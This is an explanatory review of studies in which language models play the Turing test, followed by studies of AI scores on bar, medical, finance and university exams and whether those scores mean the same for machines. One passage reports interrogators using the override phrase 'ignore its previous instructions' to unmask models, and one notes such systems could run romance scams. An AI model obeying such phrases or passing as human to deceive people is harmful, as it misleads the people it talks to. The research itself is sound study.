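Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate isn't significantly below 50%, which makes a small experiment easier to pass than a large one, even with a control. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games against online participants, or 42%, which was not significantly below chance. The same rate over 760 games would have been a clear failure. GPT-4.5 with the persona avoids this problem because it won significantly more than half its games in both groups. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker because, although it beat chance against online participants, it won only 49 of 108 games against students, which is compatible with a true win rate of about 36% to 55%.

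### Longer games

Jones and Bergen also ran a study in which 205 online participants played 396 games, each lasting the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the same persona prompt to GPT-5. It won 89 of 150 games (59%), marginally above chance. LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA 16 of 95 (17%).

Extra time may have helped interrogators a little. In the five-minute games with online participants, LLaMa had won 65% and ELIZA 27%. But the longer games involved different people, and the differences from the five-minute results could easily be luck. Interrogators in the longer games exchanged nearly three times as many messages and still did no better than chance against either language model.

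### The game that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) got almost the opposite result in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they tested GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, following Turing's 1950 description as closely as they could. Each interrogator sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each witness, and could question them for as long as they liked before labelling one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". All but one of the 37 interrogators labelled the laptops correctly.

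The same team also played Turing's original game, in which a man tries to pass as a woman, 37 times. Interrogators identified the man in 16 games (43%), so the men fooled them in 57%. On Copeland's reading, a machine has to match the men's success rate, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of it. Because 43% doesn't differ significantly from an even split, the result also supports using 50% as the pass mark when researchers haven't run their own baseline.

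Differences in game length can't explain much of the large gap between GPT-4-Turbo, which lost badly, and GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, which won. Temtsin and colleagues object to five-minute limits, and only 4 of their 74 games ended that quickly. Their games with the computer took about 14 minutes on average, and the man-woman games 24. But their analysis found no significant effect of a game's length on whether the interrogator was right, and the longer games in San Diego lasted about as long as the average one with GPT-4-Turbo. The Canterbury interrogators could also continue until they felt sure, which might have made some difference.

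The model probably explains some of the difference. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and models clearly differ, since GPT-4.5 did 17 points better than LLaMa with the same persona and time limit. GPT-4 had already done fairly well in a 2024 two-party test, in which the interrogator talks to one hidden witness and judges whether it is human. Playing a young person who used slang, GPT-4 convinced interrogators 54% of the time. But real people convinced them 67% of the time, and a two-party test is easier for a machine because the interrogator isn't also talking to a person for comparison.

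The prompts seem to be the largest difference. The Canterbury prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at the university, to answer in formal language in at most two sentences, to rarely ask a question back, and to make frequent grammatical errors. Formal language with frequent errors is an odd combination in a chat. The prompt also told the model to wait before replying, as a person would while thinking and typing. A language model can't do this by itself, so unless the software added a pause, quick replies may have exposed it. In San Diego, changing only the prompt moved GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points and LLaMa's by 18.

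Repeating the Canterbury test with GPT-4-Turbo, this time using the San Diego persona, would be the direct way to find out. It would also test the remaining explanation, that people try harder when they have rehearsed the game and have a room to themselves than when they take part in an online study.

Jones and Bergen think a model that needs a persona prompt can still pass, because ELIZA also runs on instructions that a person wrote, and a language model with no instructions would lose at once by identifying itself as an AI. Their answer is good if the question is whether the whole system can pass for human. It is less convincing if the win is meant to be evidence of the model's own understanding, because the researchers supplied the idea that a shy young person who uses slang would be convincing.

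### A prompt that the model wrote

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their Finnish-language Turing test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed the persona of a Finn between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, is sometimes evasive, and tries to seem ordinary rather than clever. Jones and Bergen had concluded that models couldn't easily work out how to seem human unless someone told them, but this newer model seems to have worked it out fairly well.

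The two researchers expected the model to lose anyway, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In May 2026, 36 people completed the game, each acting as interrogator and witness at the same time. In each round, an interrogator wrote a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and said which was which. After at least three rounds, the interrogator gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes.

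The final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The model passed by the criterion that Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance. But 33 decisions are a small sample, and the result is compatible with interrogators being right as much as 69% of the time in the long run. The software also told the model roughly how long the person's answer was and asked it to match that length, removing one possible clue. The study shows that the model has some ability to pass for a Finn, but it can't show that the two are indistinguishable.

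### What interrogators noticed

Turing imagined interrogators who asked about poetry, chess and arithmetic. In the five-minute San Diego games, they probed a witness's knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61%, asking about things like the witness's job or what they had done that day. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% they simply asked whether the witness was human. (The percentages overlap because one game could include several of these.)

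Interrogators most often based their verdicts on writing style, such as a typo, and next most often on how the conversation flowed. Some said they could just tell. They cited knowledge and reasoning much less often, and when they did, they tended to take ignorance as a sign that a witness was human. One interrogator picked a witness who didn't know something that, in their view, any AI should know. Verdicts based on a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. Turing had expected a machine to get sums wrong on purpose to pass as human, and a language model has to feign ignorance about nearly everything it knows.

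Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense, said something bizarre, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried these tactics. It isn't clear that the tactics themselves helped, since the people who thought of them may have been better interrogators in general. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on many descriptions of falling in love, so describing it isn't hard for them. Accuracy did not consistently improve with age, knowledge of language models, or frequent use of chatbots.

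In Finland, the clue that interrogators trusted most usually misled them. Sixteen of the 36 interrogators mentioned colloquial language as a sign of a human, in 23 separate judgments. They were right in 2 of these, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In one game, the interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The model's answer used a spoken form of a verb and left out a comma, and the interrogator mistook it for the human's. The human had recommended starting exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. When sociologists have run such games with human impostors, who try to pass as members of a group they don't belong to, language has been the most reliable giveaway. Segersven and Henttonen argue that people expected the model to have the same weakness and hadn't noticed that it no longer did.

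A model probably needs real conversational ability to have a chance of winning, and the style set by the persona prompt then tips many of the verdicts. Jones and Bergen say that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine has to seem more human than the actual person it is up against. They are right that slang alone wouldn't have been enough, since a witness that used slang but couldn't follow the conversation would soon lose. But the interrogator has to pick one of the two witnesses, so if both chat sensibly and one sounds more like a bored teenager, that may decide the verdict.

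### Do the texts match, or do people miss the differences?

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a machine might pass the Turing test. Its text might match human text so closely that no reader, however skilled, could separate the two, or it might contain clear differences that human readers fail to use. In the second case, a pass is better evidence about the readers than about the machine. Having a different judge assess the same text could help show which explanation is right.

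Zhao and colleagues' experiment used written answers rather than live chat. People and GPT models had read short stories in which, for example, a character lies or speaks ironically, and explained what the character meant or felt. The researchers kept only correct answers. More than 3,800 people each saw one story with two answers, one from a person and one from a model, and had to identify either the human's answer or the AI's. The researchers also had GPT-4 and GPT-5 judge the answers.

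They measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from any habit of favouring one response:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here a hit means saying "first" when the answer in question came first, and a false alarm means saying "first" when it came second. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25% has a d′ of 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35, and is right 75% of the time. Pure guessing gives a d′ of 0.

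| Who judged | Whose answers, besides people's | d′ when looking for the AI | d′ when looking for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

For a judge who doesn't favour either position, these figures mean that people correctly picked out GPT-4's answer about 75% of the time and GPT-5's about 65%. When they looked for the human's answer beside GPT-5's, they were right only about 55% of the time. With GPT-5 as the judge, accuracy was about 85% or more.

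The number for GPT-4 is negative because GPT-4 regularly identified its own model's answer as the human's. It classified the longer answer as human.

The researchers then trained a simple statistical classifier on 12 features of the text, such as length, typos, punctuation and redundancy. It separated people's answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's, which were more like people's, with 92.5%. The main clue to GPT-4's answers was that they were too long. GPT-5's were not much longer than people's, and the useful clues were their denser punctuation and lack of typos. Many people still relied on length to judge GPT-5's answers. Frequent chatbot users were better at spotting GPT-5's answers when the task was to find the AI.

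This is good evidence that people can miss clear differences, but it doesn't show that the interrogators in San Diego missed similar ones. Zhao and colleagues never asked the models to imitate people. A persona prompt changes exactly the features that gave GPT-5 away, since a model can add typos and drop commas when prompted to. Their judges also couldn't ask follow-up questions, which is an interrogator's main advantage.

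Since all the answers were correct, the differences also had little to do with whether the writer had understood the story. A classifier can identify GPT-5 by its commas even if GPT-5 followed the plot. Punctuation or slang could decide whether a machine passes a Turing test, regardless of how well it reasons.

People are sometimes better than machines at telling which speakers are human. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test with spoken dialogues in which human judges were right 72.8% of the time. Nine AI models averaged 45.3%, and several labeled nearly everything human.

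### Models that imitate one another

If much depends on the interrogator, one could drop the human interrogators and see what happens. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, define a version of the game for any two systems, A and B. One copy of B questions a hidden partner, which is either another copy of B or A pretending to be B. A passes if

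P(B guesses correctly) ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small margin that the experimenter chooses. In May 2026 they reported results for nine language models, which had played 2,160 of these games.

The models' questions were harder than those people ask. Of the games in which the interrogating model recognisably probed its partner, 62.6% included a question on a subject such as maths, science, logic or facts. Most also included questions about style or identity, so the games did not test ability alone. A combined score for imitating and detecting ranked the models in roughly the same order as standard benchmarks. But a model can be good at one skill and much weaker at the other, as GPT-5.4 fooled the others 91% of the time but was right only 55% of the time as an interrogator.

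Longer games helped only the interrogators that were already good. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, caught Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitating it in 40% of games with a single turn and 90% of games with three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, was easy to fool however many turns it had. This may partly explain why tripling the length of the San Diego games made so little difference.

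### Humanlikeness and substitution

Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence, or more exactly, how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person and how little it resembles their idea of an AI. Real people don't always fit that idea of a person, which explains how a machine can win 73% of the time. That result would make no sense if the test directly compared machines with real humans. Jones and Bergen think the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

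On this reading, test results can change even if the machines don't. In 1950 it was reasonable to think that only a person could discuss a sonnet, so intelligence was most of what a machine would need to seem human. People now expect AI to be knowledgeable and polite, so rudeness and ignorance have become signs of being human. If slangy chatbots become common, slang will presumably stop making a machine seem human.

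Jones and Bergen also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can take a person's place without the other party noticing. This reading has practical uses and doesn't require settling what intelligence is. A model that can stand in for a stranger in a short chat could do some customer service work or run a romance scam. This is one reason some laws require chatbots to identify themselves. The machine's task may be easier outside the laboratory, since most people chatting online haven't been told, as the test's judges are, that one of their two partners is a machine.

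Imitating a specific person is harder than passing for human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built to imitate one of the paper's own authors. The system used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a personality test, notes on his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages from his chats. Before each reply, the software retrieved 50 relevant passages from the archive and gave them to the model. The interrogators were friends who had known him for 2 to 13 years. They discussed set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions that would have ended the game immediately.

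In ten games, the interrogator chose between the AI and another friend pretending to be the author, and picked the AI seven times. In 20 more games, the AI played against the author himself, and interrogators picked the AI seven times. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that with so few games, neither result can be distinguished from chance. It is still plausible that the AI imitated the author better than his friends could, but not quite well enough to replace him.

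The system mostly gave itself away by overdoing the imitation. It used too many emojis and opened three messages with "Yo bruh". One friend called the others incompetent and grew suspicious when nobody objected, because the real author would have argued back. Another recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been at a bachelor party together. The interrogators didn't know that an AI was taking part, and when the researchers asked them afterwards, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

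## How well do AI systems do on professional exams?

AI systems now pass most of the professional exams that researchers have tried on them. They do best on multiple-choice questions about subjects that schools teach in much the same way everywhere. They have struggled most with long written answers about a single country's law. The scores depend on who graded the answers, and percentiles also depend on which human candidates the researchers chose for comparison.

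### The first passes

Terwiesch graded the chatbot's answers to his Wharton final in January 2023. One question was about a plant that turns iron ore into briquettes in seven steps. The slowest step limits the whole plant, and finding it takes some arithmetic, since one reactor holds 200 tons for four hours and so handles only 50 tons an hour. The chatbot found the slowest step and explained it well enough for an A+.

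It did much worse on a cranberry plant where trucks unload at five docks. Each truck carries 75 barrels and takes eight minutes, so the docks can receive

5 × (60 / 8) × 75 ≈ 2,813 barrels an hour

The chatbot multiplied 5 by 8 by 75 and got 300. It should have divided by the eight minutes instead of multiplying, and 5 × 8 × 75 is 3,000. It still named the right bottleneck, a dryer that handles 600 barrels an hour, although by its own figures the docks were slower. Terwiesch thought this deserved a C at best. He then typed in a hint, as he might have done in an oral exam, and the next answer earned at most a B−. When asked how long voters would wait for a voting machine, the chatbot answered 50 minutes, but the standard queueing formula gives 25. Terwiesch graded its overall performance at B to B−.

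The first medical results came at about the same time, when Tiffany Kung and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark on questions from all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). GPT-4 then passed all three parts without special training in medicine, and Med-PaLM 2, a Google model adapted for medicine, came close to expert clinicians on USMLE-style questions (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*).

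GPT-4's bar exam result got far more attention. When OpenAI launched the model on 14 March 2023, it said GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%.

### From a score to a percentile

Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, worked with two people from the legal AI company Casetext to test GPT-4 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states share. Half the marks are for multiple-choice questions and half for writing, which includes essays and practical tasks such as drafting a memo. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the writing, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam require 270 to pass.

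*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) examined where these numbers came from and reproduced the multiple-choice score. GPT-4 had originally answered about 76% of the questions correctly, and it did almost exactly as well over 50 new trials. Its score varied with the prompt, from 71% when it was simply told to answer the question to almost 80% when it was given detailed instructions and worked examples. Those two scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles for multiple choice among people who passed the exam.

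The writing score is less secure. Official graders get a detailed list of the points an answer should cover, and they train by grading the same 30 essays until their scores agree. Some of the paper's own authors graded GPT-4's essays. They were lawyers, but Martínez found no sign that they had trained as bar graders or used such a list. They compared the essays with answers Maryland had published as good examples, and nobody outside Maryland knows how those answers scored. At first they also knew which essays were GPT-4's. They later gave disguised samples to independent lawyers, who awarded the same scores or higher. This somewhat eases the concern about bias, but the independent lawyers probably had no official list of points either.

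The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so Katz and his colleagues estimated GPT-4's using a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups. He used another Illinois chart for July candidates. For first-time candidates, he used their national average and assumed that scores follow a bell curve. He then removed everyone below the pass mark to compare GPT-4 with people who could become lawyers.

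| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 48th | 69th | 15th |

All of these percentiles are approximate. The last one for the whole exam follows from the one above it. If 62% of first-time candidates scored below GPT-4, then on the same bell curve about 30% scored below 270. The share of successful candidates who scored below GPT-4 is then

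(0.62 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.46

This is close to the 45th percentile that Martínez gives in his results and a little under the 48th in his abstract. The writing percentile drops so far because GPT-4 scored 140, only five points above his pass mark for that half, and few people who passed scored lower than that. Small grading errors could also change the percentiles a lot. If the true writing score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates and below the 5th percentile of those who passed.

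Katz and Bommarito stood by their 90th-percentile estimate for GPT-4, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called the estimate conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with people who took the exam before the Covid-19 pandemic, when students may have learnt more. They added that their draft had mentioned the percentile only in a footnote. None of this answers the objection about February candidates. In Illinois, 43% of candidates had passed the most recent February exam, compared with 68% in July.

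Both sides agree that GPT-4 passed. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and Martínez accepts that the essay grades would have to be wildly wrong to change that. The pass would be enough for a licensing decision, since the exam isn't meant to rank candidates. The percentile matters for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, and the right comparison group is then the people who passed. The improvement over GPT-3.5 is large whichever group one picks, since Martínez put the older model at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates.

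### Scores in 2025 and 2026

University entrance exams show how quickly scores have risen. LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, has tested OpenAI's models on the University of Tokyo's entrance exam since 2024. That year GPT-4 missed the minimum passing score. In 2025 o1, an early "reasoning model" (one that works through a problem at length before answering), passed. In 2026 ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking outscored the best successful applicants in humanities and science, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores* (2026). It got a perfect score in mathematics. It also beat the top scores for law and medicine at Kyoto University. As an AI company, LifePrompt has an interest in announcing results like these, but teachers from Kawai Juku, a major cram school, graded the answers.

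Reasoning models have done similarly well in finance. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification has three levels of exams, and the third includes written answers about investment cases. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 980 mock exam questions. The oldest, GPT-3.5, failed every level, and GPT-4 failed the third. All six reasoning models passed all three. The pass marks came from earlier studies rather than from the exam's organisers, but the best models exceeded them by more than 25 points on the first two levels. Patel and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models' training data included versions of the questions.

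Results from other exams are more mixed. *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the licensing exams of 14 Korean professions. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) used the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam that experienced Polish lawyers take to join the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Hwang and colleagues used past papers from a US exam in the science and engineering that nuclear reactor operators need. The table gives the best result on each exam.

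| Exam | Model and date of report | Format | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo, science | ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, April 2026 | Problems and essays | Cram-school teachers | 503 of 550 (best applicant: 453) |
| CFA Level I, mock | Gemini 3.0 Pro, December 2025 | Multiple choice | Answer key | 97.6% |
| CFA Level II, mock | GPT-5, December 2025 | Multiple choice on cases | Answer key | 94.3% |
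| CFA Level III, mock | Gemini 3.0 Pro, December 2025 | Written answers on cases | Another AI model, o4-mini | 92.0% |
| 14 Korean licences | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode, July 2025 | Multiple choice, text only | Answer key | Passed 12 |
| Japanese bar, first part | GPT-4.1 with extra training, January 2026 | Multiple choice, combined answers | Answer key | 94.7 of 175 (pass: 93) |
| Polish appeal chamber | GPT-4.1, 2025 | Written judgment | Official jury | 37 of 100 (pass: 50) |
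| US reactor operator | Gemma 4 31B with extra training, July 2026 | Multiple choice, some diagrams | Answer key | Passed 8 of 14 papers |

The reactor result is a poor guide to what the best AI systems can do, because Hwang and colleagues chose a small model. Nuclear operators often can't send plant data to an outside company, so the researchers wanted a model that could run on a single workstation without a network. As released, the model answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. The researchers then trained it on other questions from the regulator's question bank and added software that looked up passages in engineering handbooks. Its score rose to 79.8%, just below the pass mark of 80%, and examiners don't round up. Someone with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would pass a 50-question paper about 58% of the time, so a borderline candidate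 would be expected to pass about 8 of the 14 papers, as the model did. Human candidates for a licence must also pass an exam about their own plant and an operating test.

A newer claim about the US bar exam comes from Descrybe, which sells one of the systems it tested. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 multiple-choice questions, while Descrybe's own system missed none. Scores of around 90% for the general models would be a believable improvement on GPT-4's 76%, but someone without a stake in the result should repeat the test.

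AI companies have released stronger models since most of these tests, so some of the low scores are probably out of date.

### What still lowers scores

AI systems have the clearest difficulty with local rules. In Korea, no model passed the exam for accountants or the one for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents. Hong and colleagues also compared the Korean exams with questions translated into Korean from an American test. In medicine, the models did about equally well on both, but in law they did much worse on the Korean exams, presumably because property law, unlike anatomy, differs between countries.

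A candidate with weak knowledge of local law can fail the whole exam, since most of these licences require at least 40% in every subject as well as 60% overall. Three models scored over 85% on the pharmacists' exam and still failed because of its section on law. For the same reason, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 12 exams while o1, which answered slightly more questions correctly, passed only 10.

*Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (2025) found a similar gap in India with models from 2024. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 20% on an intermediate taxation paper, but 87% and 93% on auditing and ethics. Being able to look up the law doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Poland, GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the multiple-choice test even though its software could search statutes and past rulings. The examiners thought a person with the same access would have scored almost perfectly.

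The hard subject for AI systems on the CFA exams is the profession's code of ethics. On Level II, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes in quantitative methods, but of the 24 ethics questions, GPT-5 missed 4 and Gemini missed 5. In one question, an analyst and his supervisor built an investment model for their own use and offered it to their employer, who didn't want it. They then sold it to someone else and told the employer. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the rules because they hadn't obtained written consent first. According to the answer key, neither had broken the rules. GPT-5 was stricter than the code, so a low mark in this subject doesn't necessarily indicate low ethical standards.

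An unusual answer format can also cost marks. In the Japanese bar exam, a single question may contain three statements, and the candidate has to judge each one and write the results as a string such as 212. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get all three right only

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

of the time. GPT-4.1 without extra training scored 67 of 175, well below the pass mark. Shin then trained one copy on 2,770 separate true-or-false statements, and its score fell to 64. Another copy, trained on just 460 complete questions in the original format, reached 92.3. Having the model check its own answers brought it to 94.7. Shin concludes that a model needs to practise combining judgments, and that knowing the law piece by piece isn't enough.

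That may be right, but Shin also told the model to output only the answer. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, so it couldn't work through the statements before answering. A reasoning model might pass without special training. Despite the paper's title, a candidate who passes this part still has to pass a written one.

Models can lose marks for format errors that have little to do with professional knowledge. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 58% to 29% when Hong and colleagues gave it instructions in Korean instead of English. The model kept ending its responses with an English phrase instead of following the required format, which may account for much of the drop.

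The evidence on images is thinner, because researchers often leave out questions with pictures or describe the pictures in words. LifePrompt gave ChatGPT the Tokyo and Kyoto papers as images and it got top marks, so a strong model can evidently read a printed page. Technical drawings may be harder. The reactor exam includes piping diagrams and graphs, but we can't tell from the overall score how many marks were lost on them.

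### Long answers and their graders

The same ChatGPT model that outscored Tokyo's best applicants got only 25% on essay questions in subjects such as world history. In Poland, where candidates have two hours to write a judgment on an invented case, all three models failed because of serious errors. The official jury gave each model 0 of 30 marks for its use of legal provisions. Claude 4 Sonnet cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 relied on rulings that had little to do with the case and, in the jury's view, solved a problem that wasn't in it. Yet its judgment looked so real that the jurors were at first inclined to believe it. The test used a single case with one attempt per model, and none of the three was a strong reasoning model.

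Karp and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to grade the judgments. They gave it the official criteria and a correct analysis of the case.

| Model | Jury's total | GPT-4o's total | Jury, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three, and it barely distinguished the jury's best judgment from one the jury thought should be disqualified. Newer AI graders may be closer to human ones. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared them on 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam, and the AI and human graders split over whether the final answer was correct on only one essay. Three human examiners gave that essay 0, 4 and 3 points, while Claude and Gemini each gave it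 4 and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5. The human scores varied more than the AI scores, which is a reason not to treat any single examiner's score as exact.

Long legal answers from AI can also do well with expert graders. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law, then compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is compatible with the result on Polish procurement law, because that is a small specialism and contract law is a standard subject with many textbooks. The professors were also choosing the better of two answers, not deciding whether an answer met a professional standard.

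The choice of grader matters most for the CFA's written answers, since o4-mini graded all of them. Telling Gemini 3.0 Pro to think step by step raised its score from 86.6% to 92.0%, but Patel and colleagues warn that part of the gain may come from AI graders' preference for longer answers. The passing result seems more reliable than the exact score. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tested 23 models on mock Level III exams under two grading methods, and several leading models passed under both.

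## Does an exam score mean the same for a machine as for a person?

GPT-4 scored 298 on the bar exam. A person with that score would have passed, and the pass would have been good evidence that they were ready to start work as a lawyer. Whether it is equally good evidence about GPT-4 depends on how examiners infer readiness from a score. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* gives the example of a candidate who sees the exam paper the night before. Examiners will disqualify that candidate however well they do, because their score no longer supports the conclusions people usually draw from one.

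### From a score to a licence

Kane, the measurement specialist who described licensing as a chain of inferences, distinguishes four of them. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, apply his scheme to AI:

- **Scoring:** the mark correctly records how well the candidate answered these questions.
- **Generalisation:** the candidate would do about as well on other questions of the same kind, on another day.
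- **Extrapolation:** someone who does well on such questions will also do well in practice.
- **Decision:** it is therefore reasonable to give the candidate a licence.

Scoring works in much the same way for a person and a machine, at least when anyone can check the answers against a key, but it fails if the questions are bad. *Medmarks* (2026) lists some bad questions from popular medical benchmarks, standard sets of questions for testing AI models. One asks which blade angle suits a dental procedure but offers only the letters A, B, C and D as options, so a model can get it right only by guessing or by having seen the question before.

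To assess generalisation, examiners check whether candidates who do well on some questions also do well on others. *The MIR 2018 Exam* analysed the answers of 3,868 doctors to Spain's exam for specialty training and found a reliability of 0.944, where 1 is perfect, so a different set of similar questions would have ranked those doctors in much the same order. But Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, point out that a test's statistics need not hold for a language model, because it doesn't belong to the population on which examiners calibrated the test.

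Extrapolation from an exam score to ability at work depends most on facts about people. The bar exam doesn't test whether a candidate can read a rambling letter from a client, notice that two of its dates conflict, and remember next week what the client wanted. It doesn't need to, because a person who can recall an obscure rule of property law can almost always do those things too. People learn to read letters and keep appointments before they learn law, and during their years of legal training, teachers and employers would notice if they couldn't do these things.

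A language model learns differently from a person, so abilities that go together in people may not go together in the model. It may well be excellent at reading letters, but a bar exam score wouldn't show that. Similarly, *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?* cites research linking success in licensing exams to better outcomes for patients, but that research is about human practitioners. Researchers would have to establish the link again for machines.

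The decision to license a person also relies on supervised training and a character check, which a model hasn't had.

### What people and models find hard

If a score means the same for a model as for a person, then at a minimum, roughly the same questions should be hard for both. García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested this with the exams Spain held in January 2026 to rank candidates for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Each question has four options. A correct answer earns three points and a wrong one loses a point, so blind guessing gains nothing on average.

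The researchers tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku). They gave each of the six a neutral prompt and a prompt to act as an expert, for a total of 12 configurations. The best configuration answered 795 of the 839 valid questions correctly, or 94.8%. The average human candidate got 65% in medicine, 61% in pharmacy and 56% in nursing.

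The researchers then worked out each question's item facility, the share of test takers who answer it correctly, so a higher facility means an easier question. They calculated it separately for the human candidates and the 12 configurations. The Spearman correlation between the two groups' rankings was 0.40, on a scale where 1 means both groups put the questions in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

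That figure is hard to interpret alone, because the models made so few mistakes. All 12 configurations were right on 668 of the 828 questions with complete data, and nobody can rank questions that every model gets right. So García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated the correlation they would expect if the models were simply stronger candidates on the same scale as people. Their basic formula was

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

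where a is the test taker's ability and d is the question's difficulty. They set each question's difficulty from the human results and gave all the models the same extra ability, enough to match their real average score. Suppose the extra ability is 3. A question that half of people get right then becomes one that models get right 95% of the time, and a question that 20% of people get right goes up to 83%. Models still find the harder question harder, but the gap is much smaller.

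In 2,000 simulations the expected correlation was 0.63, and no simulation produced a correlation as low as 0.40. There were also 147 questions that all 12 configurations answered correctly but fewer than half of the human candidates got right, compared with about 51 predicted by the simulation.

So the models don't look like very good human candidates. The size of the gap is less certain, because the 12 configurations are not independent test takers. Half of them are GPT-5.2, which will often give the same answer whichever prompt it gets. Formulas like this one normally assume that answers are independent once the question's difficulty is fixed. If independent test takers each have an 80% chance of getting a question right, 12 of them will all get it right about 7% of the time, but three will all get it right about 51% of the time. Near-duplicates therefore give more unanimous answers than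 the simulation would produce, and they make the ranking of questions noisier. This probably explains some of the difference between 0.40 and 0.63. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, and they say that another statistical model with a single scale of difficulty might still fit the data.

Results are similar in other subjects. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* compared 18 models with people on test questions in reading, US history and economics. The models' responses matched people's better in reading than in the other two subjects, but the match was not very strong overall. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), ten models consistently underestimated how hard the questions were on a 1,031-question national test in Brazil. This matters to examiners who hoped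 to try out new questions on models instead of students.

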